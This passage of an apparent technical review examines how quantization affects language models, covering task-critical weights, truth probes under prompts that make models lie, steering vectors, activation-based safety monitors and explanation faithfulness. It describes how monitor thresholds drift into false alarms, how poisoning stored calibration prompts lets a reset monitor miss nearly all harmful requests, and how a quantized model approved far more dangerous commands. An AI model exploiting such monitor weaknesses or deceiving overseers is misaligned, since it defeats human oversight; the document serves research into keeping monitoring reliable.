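These findings are compatible with those of Gupta and colleagues, because the harm depends on both the initial damage and the share that the network fails to repair. Suppose rounding reduces the heads' contribution in a small model by 1.0 logits, and 20 percent of that loss remains after compensation. The model's output falls by 0.20 logits. If rounding reduces the heads' contribution in a large model by only 0.2 logits and 75 percent of the loss remains, the output falls by 0.15. The large model does slightly better although it repairs a much smaller share of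 the damage. If its heads also lost 1.0 logits, its output would fall by 0.75.

The measured shares for quantized heads are 0.55 at 410M and 0.91 at 12B, so the larger model loses less at the output only if its retrieval heads lose less than about 60 percent of what the smaller model's lose. None of these studies measured both the loss in the retrieval heads and the loss at the output in normally quantized models. A future study could do so by quantizing each whole Pythia model with GPTQ and recording both losses.

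Until then, a developer should not assume that a quantization setting harmless in a small model will be harmless in a large one. The effect might also contribute to the losses on long inputs at 4 bits, since the method for finding retrieval heads comes from research on long contexts. The prompts here were only one sentence long, so this remains a guess.

### Keeping task-critical weights at higher precision

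If a task depends heavily on a small part of the network, a quantizer can protect that part. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, do this for individual weights. They run examples of the task through the full-precision model and give each weight $w$ the score

$$s = |w| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right| \cdot |\hat{w} - w|$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the rounded weight and $\partial L/\partial w$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the task. The method keeps roughly the top 0.35 percent of weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest with GPTQ.

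A weight's gradient multiplied by its rounding error estimates how much rounding that weight alone would change the loss. With a gradient of 2, the estimate is 0.06 for a weight of 0.33 that rounds to 0.30, and 0.08 for a weight of 0.04 that rounds to 0. Multiplying each estimate by the size of its weight reverses the order, giving scores of about 0.020 and 0.003.

Xiao and colleagues include the weight's size in the score to avoid overlooking important weights that lie near a grid value. This can't fully work, because a weight exactly on the grid still scores zero, but it raised 2-bit accuracy on the MMLU exam slightly, from 47.75 to 49.19 percent.

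The gradient includes a weight's effect through all the later layers, so the score is closer to the harm at the output than to a component's direct contribution, and it accounts for some compensation. But it treats each weight separately and assumes small changes, while 2-bit rounding makes large changes to nearly all weights at once.

Each protected weight takes about 32 bits because the file also records its position. Protecting 0.35 percent of the weights raises the average from 2 bits per weight to about 2.1. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SliM-LLM, the strongest existing method in the comparison, gives some groups of weights an extra bit and takes one from others.

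| Version | School mathematics | MMLU | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 73.46% | 66.51% | 67.6% |
| GPTQ, 2-bit | 2.86% | 26.76% | 0.15% |
| SliM-LLM, 2-bit | 20.12% | 34.84% | 0% |
| Task-Circuit, 2-bit | 36.11% | 49.19% | 21.92% |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 51.96% | 56.30% | 36.65% |
| SliM-LLM, 3-bit | 66.24% | 61.95% | 58.32% |
| Task-Circuit, 3-bit | 67.07% | 63.28% | 60.41% |

The gains at 2 bits are large, but the model still loses half of its mathematics score and two thirds of its score on database queries. At 3 bits, the method keeps about 90 percent or more of the original accuracy on all three tasks, only slightly more than SliM-LLM keeps.

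Larger models again did better. With the same method at 2 bits, Qwen2.5-32B kept 88 percent of its MMLU score and Qwen2.5-7B kept 76 percent. The 2-bit 32B model scored 72.5 percent with about 8.4 GB of weights, close to the 73.9 percent that the 7B model scored at 16 bits with nearly twice the memory.

The main risk is to tasks the developer did not tune for. Xiao and colleagues used three different kinds of text to choose which weights to protect, then tested Llama on MMLU's humanities questions.

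| Text used for tuning | Humanities accuracy, 2-bit | Humanities accuracy, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities questions | 47.98% | 60.23% |
| Science and mathematics questions | 37.60% | 59.86% |
| Encyclopedia articles | 31.16% | 56.48% |

At 2 bits, changing the tuning text from humanities to science lowered the model's score by 10 points, even though both sets were multiple-choice questions from the same exam. With encyclopedia text, the model scored only 6 points above guessing. At 3 bits the differences were much smaller. A 2-bit build tuned for database queries might therefore do badly in ordinary conversation, although Xiao and colleagues did not test tasks that different.

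The choice of text matters less at higher precision. With plain 4-bit GPTQ, tuning on school mathematics instead of general web text raised the mathematics score only from 62.6 to 65.0 percent, while at 3 bits it raised the score from 17.5 to 52.0.

Few people could repeat the selection on their own machines, because computing the gradients for a 7-billion-parameter model took nearly three hours and up to 93 GB of graphics memory. Users will mostly download builds that somebody else has tuned, so the publisher should state which tasks the tuning data covered.

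## Truth probes and steering vectors on quantized models

Truth probes measure a model's activations along a particular direction, and steering vectors shift activations along one. Developers often find these directions in the full-precision model, and rounding during quantization could rotate them or obscure them with noise.

Most directions that researchers have tested still work at 8 and 4 bits. But a model can give a false answer while a probe still reads the truth from its activations. A safety monitor can also start raising false alarms even though its probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones.

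### Training a truth probe with one topic held out

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, trained truth probes on statements about six topics: city locations, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries, and general scientific facts. One false statement is "Indium has the symbol As." They asked each model to answer "True" or "False" and recorded the residual stream at every layer for the last token before the answer.

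At each layer they fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies every number in the activation by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability that the statement is true. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each topic had been the test. A probe might learn that statements about a certain country are usually true, but that shortcut would not help it on a held-out topic such as chemical symbols.

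In both the 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-bit AWQ build, average accuracy rose sharply from the lower to the middle layers and levelled off near 1.0 in the upper ones. Accuracy was nearly the same whether the prompt asked for truthful answers or told the model to deceive the user.

The activations did change somewhat. Fu and colleagues also divided the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group, and this ratio was highest in the original models. The ratio can fall without much effect on a probe's accuracy. Suppose true statements average 3 on some scale and false ones −3, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is 9, and a cutoff at zero classifies 99.9 percent correctly. If rounding moves the averages to 2.5 and −2.5, the ratio drops to 6.25, but accuracy drops only to 99.4 percent.

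The study appears to have fitted separate probes to each version of the model. If so, it shows that a probe can read truth from the 4-bit model, but not that a probe trained on the original model would still work on the 4-bit one.

### A readable truth signal and a false answer

Prompts such as "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies" often made the models give wrong answers, but the probes still separated true from false. Fu and colleagues say that the models "know" the truth internally, meaning only that a linear classifier can find it.

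The two results are compatible because the model's answer depends on the instruction as well as the statement. To lie reliably about indium, a model has to represent that the statement is false and then answer "True". A truth probe therefore can't predict whether the answer will be truthful unless we also know how the model will use that information.

The probe may also reach its high accuracy more simply, by reading the model's planned answer and reversing it. By the last token before the answer, the upper layers already encode whether the model will write "True" or "False". If the model lies about 95 of 100 statements, reversing its planned answer gives the correct label 95 times. A probe trained on activations from deceptive prompts could learn to do this. Training the probe under an honest prompt and testing it under a deceptive one would show whether it reads the truth or the planned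 answer.

These results are not evidence that quantization damaged the models. Deceptive prompts misled them at 16, 4 and 2 bits, and a model that lies when told to is following its instructions. To show that quantization makes a model easier to mislead, researchers would need to compare how much the same prompt lowers accuracy at each precision. Fu and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

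### Answers at 4 and 2 bits

With an ordinary prompt, most 4-bit models answered about as accurately as their originals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for selected models. The last two columns cover statements that join two claims with "and" or "or".

| Model and version | Affirmative | Negated | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16-bit | 97.17 | 93.24 | 94.95 | 55.91 |
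| AWQ, 4-bit | 95.11 | 91.81 | 90.36 | 54.60 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 96.79 | 93.43 | 94.93 | 59.43 |
| AQLM 1x16, 2-bit | 85.11 | 92.03 | 91.34 | 48.78 |
| AQLM 2x8, 2-bit | 68.48 | 49.41 | 81.08 | 63.45 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 16-bit | 98.03 | 97.15 | 96.67 | 90.21 |
| AQLM 1x16, 2-bit | 97.17 | 94.82 | 93.40 | 83.98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 16-bit | 96.25 | 93.27 | 91.81 | 58.20 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 94.06 | 90.35 | 73.73 | 41.55 |
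| GPTQ, 4-bit | 95.87 | 93.49 | 93.35 | 55.37 |

The two 2-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B store each group of eight weights differently. The 1x16 build picks one pattern from a list of 65,536, while the 2x8 build adds together two patterns, each from a list of 256. Both use 16 bits per group, but the paper's table shows that accuracy on negated statements fell to 49.41 percent, about chance, in the 2x8 build and was still 92.03 percent in the 1x16 build. The paper's discussion instead attributes the collapse to the 1x16 build. The table is more likely to be right, because a 2x8 build of Mistral-7B also fell on negated statements, from 86.16 to 52.74 percent.

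Ignoring the word "not" can't fully explain the 2x8 build's errors. The build was right on 68.48 percent of affirmative statements, so ignoring "not" would have made it right on about 31.5 percent of negated ones. The probe results cover only 16-bit models and 4-bit AWQ builds, so they don't show whether truth was still readable in the 2x8 build. It would have been the most informative build to probe, since computation can collapse at 2 bits.

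The 2-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B lost only 1 to 6 points, but large size does not guarantee a small loss. A 2-bit version of the older Llama-3-70B fell from 91.43 to 68.81 percent on "or" statements.

Qwen2.5-14B is the exception at 4 bits. Its AWQ build lost 18 points on "and" statements and 17 on "or" statements, where it scored below chance, while its GPTQ build stayed within 3 points of the original. In Wang and colleagues' factual recall tests, however, the GPTQ build of this model did badly and the AWQ build did well. Neither method was consistently worse, so the problem probably lies in particular builds or test setups.

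The study also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B gave its highest probability to the best answer on 38.61 percent of questions at 16 bits, 36.45 percent with AWQ and 30.63 percent with the 2x8 build. When the model wrote its own answers, the 1x16 build scored higher than the 16-bit original on a combined measure of truth and informativeness, at 26.39 percent against 16.51. Its answers were more often informative but no more truthful (59.74 percent against 60.11), so the combined score could make a damaged model look improved.

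### Steering vectors computed at each precision

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) tested whether steering still works in quantized versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared 16-bit models with 8-bit and NF4 versions made with the bitsandbytes library, and left activations in 16 bits.

The sentiment vector was built from pairs of positive and negative texts. It is the average positive activation minus the average negative activation at one middle layer, scaled to length 1. If the averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), the difference is (2, 0), which scales to (1, 0). Steering at strength 5 adds (5, 0), so an activation of (2, 2) moves to (7, 2).

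They computed a new vector for each quantized model from the same pairs of texts. The 8-bit vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with those from the 16-bit models, and the 4-bit vectors had similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. The lowest value, from Llama, corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees. Steering the 4-bit Llama with the original vector would apply about 95 percent of that vector's length along the new direction and 33 percent at right angles to it.

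Even within one model, two vectors differ if they come from different examples, so a cosine needs a baseline. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, estimates how closely vectors from two halves of the same data should agree:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples of each kind before the split, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\rho$ is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread in one dimension. With $n = 89$, $d = 1{,}536$ and a measured $\rho$ of 61.33, the expected cosine is 0.982.

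Varshney applied this check to the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using simulated quantization. At 8 bits, the direction's cosine similarity with the original was 0.9999, so the test detected no movement. At 4 bits, it was 0.9647, while directions computed from two halves of the data in the 4-bit model had an average similarity of 0.9803 (standard deviation 0.0052). The 4-bit direction had therefore rotated by more than sampling noise would explain.

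Bhandari and Wade used the same texts at every precision, which cancels much of the sampling noise, but they did not report this baseline. Their 4-bit cosines may therefore reflect real rotation, noisier estimates or both. A rotation of this size doesn't necessarily stop steering from working, so the effect on the model's output is better evidence of whether steering still works.

### Capability cost at the same behavioural effect

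Steering often makes a model worse at other tasks. Comparing two models at the same strength would be misleading, because that strength might change the sentiment of one more than the other. Bhandari and Wade therefore looked for the strength $\alpha^*$ at which each model reached the same target effect. In most runs the target was half of the largest effect seen in the 16-bit model. The capability cost is

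$$\mathrm{cost} = A(0) - A(\alpha^*)$$

where $A$ is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Suppose steering the original model to a target sentiment lowers its accuracy from 0.90 to 0.86, a drop of 4 points. The quantized model requires a higher steering strength to reach the same sentiment, and its accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.83. Its drop is only 3 points, even though it is less accurate than the original both with and without steering.

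They had planned to measure capability with MMLU, but its scores stayed flat at every steering strength. They steered only the last token, and a multiple-choice question needs only one predicted token, so the vector acted just once. When they steered every token instead, MMLU accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. A one-token test can therefore miss damage that appears when a steered model writes a longer answer.

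The sentiment experiment covered three of the models. The table shows how much more accuracy the quantized version lost from steering than the 16-bit version did, in percentage points, with 90 percent confidence intervals. Negative numbers mean that the quantized version lost less.

| Model | 8-bit | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to +1.6) | +1.4 (−1.6 to +4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 (−3.9 to +6.3) | +1.2 (−5.5 to +7.9) |
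| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to +2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| Combined | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to +3.3) |

Before collecting the data, Bhandari and Wade decided that a difference of up to 3 points would be too small to matter. They call a result "equivalent" if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3, "meaningfully worse" if it lies entirely above +3, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The combined 8-bit result is equivalent, but the combined 4-bit result is inconclusive because its interval runs from 6.7 points better to 3.3 points worse.

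Every single-model result is inconclusive too. Mistral's 4-bit result falls in this category because the rule has no label for a quantized model with a lower cost. At 4 bits, Mistral is far below zero and the other two models are slightly above it, a difference that isn't visible in the combined figure. The 8-bit result is encouraging but preliminary, because the full plan called for four models and three behaviours.

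After quantization, the steering strength needed for the target effect ranged from 0.74 to 1.12 times the 16-bit value. A developer who keeps the old strength could therefore get a noticeably stronger or weaker effect.

### Longer and shorter reasoning

Bhandari and Wade also made a vector from verbose and terse answers to the same prompts, to control how much reasoning a model writes. Adding this vector lengthened the answers gradually at first. Qwen's median answer, for example, rose from 203 to 258 tokens. At higher strengths the models kept writing until they hit the 2,048-token limit, and then failed altogether.

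Shortening worked much less well. The largest reduction before failure was about 30 percent in Llama, 27 in Mistral, 15 in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. Slightly stronger steering made the models stop at once and return nothing.

The curves had similar shapes at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and quantization did not make failures start at much lower steering strengths. The usable range depended far more on the model than on the precision. Mistral worked reliably only at strengths between −4 and 4, compared with −200 to 200 for Gemma, whose activations are much larger. For developers who control length by steering, the share of failed answers is a better warning sign than the average length.

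The study could not reliably compare steering costs for length. Its rule set the target halfway between the normal length and the result farthest from it. If a model normally writes 200 tokens, can reach 260 with steering, and returns nothing when it fails, the farthest result is zero and the target becomes 100 tokens, which no working setting produces. Excluding strengths with many failures fixed most of this, but the remaining estimates were too uncertain to show whether quantization raises the cost.

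### Mistral's accuracy before any steering

Bhandari and Wade draw what they consider their sharpest warning for deployment from the table of GSM8K accuracy with no steering vector added.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.911 | 0.906 | 0.877 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.874 | 0.842 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.767 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.545 | 0.480 | 0.365 |

At 4 bits, Mistral lost a third of its accuracy. This drop is unlikely to be chance, because the sentiment runs used separate samples of problems and showed almost the same drop, from 0.544 to 0.351. Some of it could come from answers that exceeded the 512-token limit, since the test marks unfinished answers as wrong.

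By comparison, sentiment steering lowered the 16-bit models' scores by only 2 to 5 points. The 18-point loss in 4-bit Mistral also helps explain why steering seemed to lower its score less, since the model already had fewer correct answers to lose.

Neither the cosine similarities nor the steering penalties would have revealed this loss. Mistral-7B's calibration error also barely changed at 4 bits in Zhong and colleagues' tests. Running a few hundred mathematics problems through the quantized model would have shown the loss directly.

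### Reusing steering from the full-precision model

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested whether a steering vector from the original model also works in the quantized one, which Bhandari and Wade did not test. The experiments used steering to reduce toxic language in Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, a small IBM model. If the original vector still works, developers don't have to fit a new one for every build.

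The simplest method pushes every token by the same vector, the difference between the average non-toxic and toxic activations. Makarov also tested a map that pushes different tokens in different directions. It sorts the toxic activations into 32 clusters and the non-toxic ones into another 32. It then pairs them by optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another while moving everything as little as possible. Each toxic cluster $i$ gets a displacement $D_i$ toward the non-toxic clusters paired with it, and an activation $x$ becomes

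$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_i w_i(x) D_i$$

where the weights $w_i(x)$ are largest for the clusters nearest to $x$. Suppose three quarters of toxic activations belong to a cluster with displacement (4, 0) and the rest to one with (0, 4). The single vector is their weighted average, (3, 1), and pushes every token that way. The map pushes a token near the larger cluster by almost exactly (4, 0).

At strength 3, maps fitted on the full-precision model and maps refitted on the NF4 model both removed 88 to 92 percent of the unsteered quantized model's toxicity. Reusing the full-precision map on the NF4 model never left significantly more toxicity than refitting it. The data rule out an increase of more than 14 percent of the toxicity that the single vector leaves at full precision. For Granite, the increase is at most 0.007 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, compared with a score of 0.213 for the unsteered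 model.

Quantization moved the steering directions. When Makarov refitted a simpler version of the map on the NF4 models, its average push shifted by 11 to 13 percent of its length, about as much as the single vector did. At 8 bits the shift was only 2 to 3 percent, no more than refitting at full precision could cause. A 12 percent shift perpendicular to the original vector gives a cosine similarity of about 0.993 between the old and new vectors, so these vectors moved less than most of the 4-bit ones in Bhandari and Wade's tests.

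Quantizing to NF4 without steering raised the average toxicity score by 12 percent in Granite and 8 percent in Gemma, although the rise in Gemma was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Repetition may explain part of the increase, since the 4-bit models' output was slightly more repetitive.

These results cover two small models and answers of at most 50 tokens. The main toxicity classifier was trained on the same collection of comments that Makarov used to fit the steering, so the steering may partly suppress whatever that classifier detects. Steering at strength 3 also raised perplexity on harmless prompts by 23 to 37 percent, including with the single vector.

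### Safety monitors moved to quantized models

Probes can also serve as safety monitors that check a model's activations for harmful requests or other warning signs. They add little computation because the model produces these activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) informed the misuse monitors in Google's products. If a company later quantizes a monitored model, it needs to know whether the existing probe still works.

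In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to modified versions of the same models. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. The last column shows the number of probes whose AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

| Change to the model | Probes tested | Median change in AUROC | Large drops |
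|---|---|---|---|
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit and NF4 | 480 | −0.0021 | 1.5% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.0059 | 3.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.0062 | 0.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.0374 | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuning of an NF4 model | 240 | −0.0571 | 53.8% |

Only 16 of the 840 tests on quantized models showed a large drop, and no probe's AUROC fell below 0.70. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, harmed the probes far more. Retrained probes typically recovered 98 percent of the drop, so most of the information was still there after fine-tuning, but it no longer lay along the old direction.

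The 840 tests provide less evidence than 840 independent tests would, because they reuse two models and four sets of prompts. The GPTQ, AWQ and 8-bit activation results come only from Qwen. None of the methods rotates the residual stream, so the results don't cover builds that do. Still, the direct evidence favours reusing probes at 8 and 4 bits, even though many SAE features degrade under simple rounding.

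If a probe fails, it may be possible to avoid collecting new labels. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed examples. This description works in any model that has processed the same examples. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes between entirely different models, the probes kept on average at least 85 percent of their AUROC above chance. At 85 percent, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would drop to 0.84.

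### Alarm thresholds after a model changes

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks cases, but a monitor also needs a threshold. Suppose three harmless requests score 1, 2 and 3, three harmful ones score 5, 6 and 7, and the alarm threshold is 4. If a change to the model adds 2.5 to every score, the harmful requests still rank highest and AUROC stays at 1. But two harmless requests now score 4.5 and 5.5 and trigger the alarm.

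Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that a probe's false alarm rate can rise when developers release a new version of the model. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then kept it for the new version. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in the 18 main comparisons.

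These updates involved further training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to quantization. Varshney notes that some quantizers add offsets that could shift scores in the same way, and Duan did not measure false alarms at a fixed threshold. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) reports a related failure in a quantized model's own decisions about whether computer commands were safe. With 4-bit AWQ, the AUROC of this 4-billion-weight model fell only from 0.895 to 0.830, but the share of dangerous commands it approved rose from about 41 to 89 percent.

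Resetting the threshold is easy if shifted scores are the only problem. The operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the quantized model and sets the threshold at the score that flags 1 percent of them. This doesn't require new labels or the full-precision model. In Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons, it brought the false alarm rate back to within 4 percent of its target. However, the stored prompts must be trustworthy. When an attacker replaced 1 percent of them with well-chosen harmful ones, the reset monitor caught fewer than 2 percent of harmful requests.

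A new threshold helps much less if rounding has weakened the signal. In Varshney's constructed examples, it recovered 91 percent of the accuracy lost to a large shift in scores but only 17 to 37 percent of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal. An operator can tell the two apart by plotting the quantized model's scores against the original's on the same prompts.

Monitors that read the model's answer as it is written face another difficulty because the answer can change. Khatri (2026) measured this in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, using 16-bit and 32-bit number formats and different batch sizes. Only 0.076 percent of a probe's verdicts changed when it read the prompt, but 12.9 percent changed when it read generated text that had diverged. Low-bit quantization changes text more often, so verdicts on answers will probably vary more than verdicts on prompts.

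An accurate probe can't show that the model will act on what the probe detects. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 study of compressed models in which a probe for harmful requests kept its AUROC, but the stable AUROC did not guarantee that the model still refused those requests.

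## Explanations of a quantized model's decisions

Quantization can change a model's explanation of a decision without changing the decision. The explanation may be a heat map of the parts of a picture that mattered to an image classifier, or a paragraph that a language model writes to justify its answer. Users and auditors may see such an explanation beside each decision, but they rarely see the model's activations.

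Some networks keep nearly the same heat maps when quantized to 4 bits, while others produce almost unrelated ones at 8 bits. Part of that change may be random variation in how the maps are made. Quantization makes language models' explanations only slightly worse on average, but much worse in a few quantized models.

### How Grad-CAM and LIME make a heat map

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, compared the heat maps of five convolutional networks before and after quantization. They trained the networks to tell pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles. They then quantized only the weights, from 32 bits to either 8 or 4, with a method that keeps each neuron's output close to the original.

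Grad-CAM builds its heat map from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score $y$ over the map's $Z$ positions. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative values with zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

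Suppose two feature maps have values of (3, 0) and (1, 4) for the left and right halves of an image, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum is (1.25, −1), so the heat map is (1.25, 0) and highlights only the left half.

LIME needs only the network's outputs. It divides the image into segments, makes many copies with random segments hidden, and records the network's prediction for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which segments are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The heat map shows each segment's coefficient as its importance.

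Rabbi and colleagues scored the agreement between two maps in three ways. Pearson correlation compares all the pixels, and structural similarity compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. The third score is the Jaccard index of the most important 20 percent of pixels in each map. If two maps were unrelated, 4 percent of all pixels would be in the top 20 percent of both maps and 36 percent would be in the top 20 percent of at least one, so the index would be about 0.11.

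### Agreement at 8 and 4 bits

The table gives the average agreement with the full-precision maps.

| Network | Grad-CAM correlation, 8-bit | 4-bit | LIME correlation, 8-bit | 4-bit | LIME top-20% overlap, 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.799 | 0.780 |
| VGG-19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.692 | 0.439 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 | 0.432 | 0.235 |
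| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.146 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.143 | 0.128 |

Rabbi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal but give no figures for individual networks, so it is unclear whether the networks whose maps changed most also lost the most accuracy.

DenseNet-161 hardly changed at 8 or 4 bits. EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps broke down at 4 bits, but they were already close to chance at 8 bits, with an overlap of 0.143. On one bicycle photograph, this network's confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits. If that photograph is typical, 8-bit quantization weakened the network's predictions as well as its explanations.

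### The missing repeat at full precision

LIME can give different maps for the same network because it hides segments at random. Suppose a network gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.9 if at least one wheel is visible and 0.1 if neither is. One LIME run tests the image with both wheels visible, with only the front wheel visible, and with neither visible. The linear model fitted to these results gives the front wheel a coefficient of 0.8 and the rear wheel zero. If a second run shows the rear wheel alone instead of the front wheel alone, the rear wheel gets 0.8 and the front wheel zero. Real runs use many more copies of the image and vary less, but they cannot test every combination of segments.

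A control is needed in which LIME is run twice on the full-precision network with different random copies of the image. If those two maps correlated at 0.95, EfficientNet-B0's correlation of 0.228 after quantization would be strong evidence of a change, but if they correlated at only 0.25, it would mean very little. Rabbi and colleagues don't report such a repeat, the number of copies, or whether each version of a network was given the same ones.

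DenseNet-161's LIME correlation of 0.987 shows that LIME can be repeatable, although it may vary more on other networks. Grad-CAM has no random step, so the fall in EfficientNet-B0's Grad-CAM correlation to 0.670 almost certainly comes from a change that quantization made to the network. The LIME figures may exaggerate the size of that change.

### Whether a changed map means changed reasoning

Rabbi and colleagues also tested whether the maps identify regions that affect the prediction. In the deletion test, they blacked out pixels, starting with those the map ranked most important, and tracked how quickly the network's confidence fell. In the insertion test, they restored pixels to a blurred image in the same order and tracked how quickly confidence rose. A more faithful map produces a larger gap between the two scores.

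For EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps, the gap was 0.156 at full precision, 0.179 at 8 bits and 0.141 at 4 bits. The quantized models' maps were about as faithful as the full-precision model's, although they highlighted different places. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that quantization did not noticeably change the features behind the original predictions. But similar scores do not show that the features are the same. If a network relies equally on a vehicle's front and rear wheels, a map highlighting either one would get the same score.

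A better test would black out the regions highlighted in the original network's map and measure how much the quantized network's confidence drops. If the drop is as large as the one from blacking out the regions in the quantized network's own map, the quantized network still relies on the original regions.

If an explanation map was poor before quantization, a large change in it afterward is weak evidence that the network decides differently. For MobileNetV2 at full precision, the LIME gap was only 0.056, compared with 0.312 for Grad-CAM, so LIME had barely identified the important regions.

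The choice of heat-map method can also affect which network looks more stable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared chest X-ray classifiers before and after fine-tuning, using only images that every network classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, the overlap between old and new maps was 0.777 for InceptionV3 and 0.699 for DenseNet-201. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, reversed the order, with 0.643 for InceptionV3 and 0.690 for DenseNet-201. Rabbi and colleagues' results are more consistent, since EfficientNet-B0 came last with both methods. Still, their advice to use DenseNet-161 in healthcare is based on two simple tasks.

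In *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, Chung, Kim and Choi tested three networks at 4 bits on 500 photographs. Explanations from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, changed less than those from Grad-CAM or integrated gradients, the method used in the neuron study.

Chung and colleagues quantized the layers from first to last and found that small errors in early layers harmed the maps more than larger errors in later ones. They suggest keeping early layers at higher precision. However, they always quantized the early layers first, when the maps' agreement was still highest and could fall the most. Repeating the test from last to first would show how much of the effect comes from the order.

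### Images whose label changed

Rabbi and colleagues separately examined images that the network classified correctly only before quantization. For these images, the Grad-CAM maps from before and after quantization differed greatly. At 8 bits, the networks' average correlations on the food images ranged from −0.626 to −0.051, and the top-20 percent overlap was mostly below 0.12, about chance level. The researchers conclude that the quantized networks made these mistakes because they relied on different parts of the image.

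A simpler possible explanation is that the two maps in each pair are for different classes. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, and in a two-class task the evidence for one class usually counts against the other. If the weights in the earlier example change sign, the sum becomes (−1.25, 1) and the heat map becomes (0, 1), which highlights the other half of the image. Maps for "pizza" and "steak" could therefore look like opposites even if they came from the same network. A fair comparison requires both maps to explain the same class, but the paper doesn't specify whether they do.

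### Explanations that a language model writes

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested two sizes of Llama 3 and four of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion weights. They compared the full-precision models with 4-bit and 8-bit versions made with GPTQ, AWQ and the bitsandbytes library. Each model explained its answers and wrote counterfactual examples, which are small edits to the input that should change the answer.

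Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what drove the model's answer, and it is different from the explanation's quality. Suppose a loan officer's prompt includes the remark "I think we should refuse", and the model recommends refusal because of it. If the model then explains the refusal with a clear paragraph about the applicant's income, the explanation has high quality but is unfaithful.

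Wang and colleagues measured the quality of explanations by comparing them with human-written ones and by using another model to find errors. For counterfactuals, they measured fluency and the size of the edit. They report average losses in quality of up to 4.4 percent, but some cases were much worse. When Qwen2.5-7B explained its verdicts on health claims, the score for similarity to human explanations fell from −4.41 to −7.84 at 8 bits with bitsandbytes (higher is better), but was −4.35 at 4 bits. Rounding error alone probably isn't the cause, because 8-bit quantization did more harm even though it rounds less coarsely.

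Across the quantized versions of each model, accuracy had little or no correlation with the quality of written explanations (−0.16 to 0.13).

### Three tests of faithfulness

The researchers checked counterfactuals for self-consistency. Suppose a model classifies "The man is awake" as contradicting "A man sleeps on a sofa". When the researchers ask for an edit that would make the first sentence follow from the second, the model changes "sleeps" to "reads". They then give it the edited pair as a new question and count the counterfactual as faithful if the model now classifies the first sentence as following from the second.

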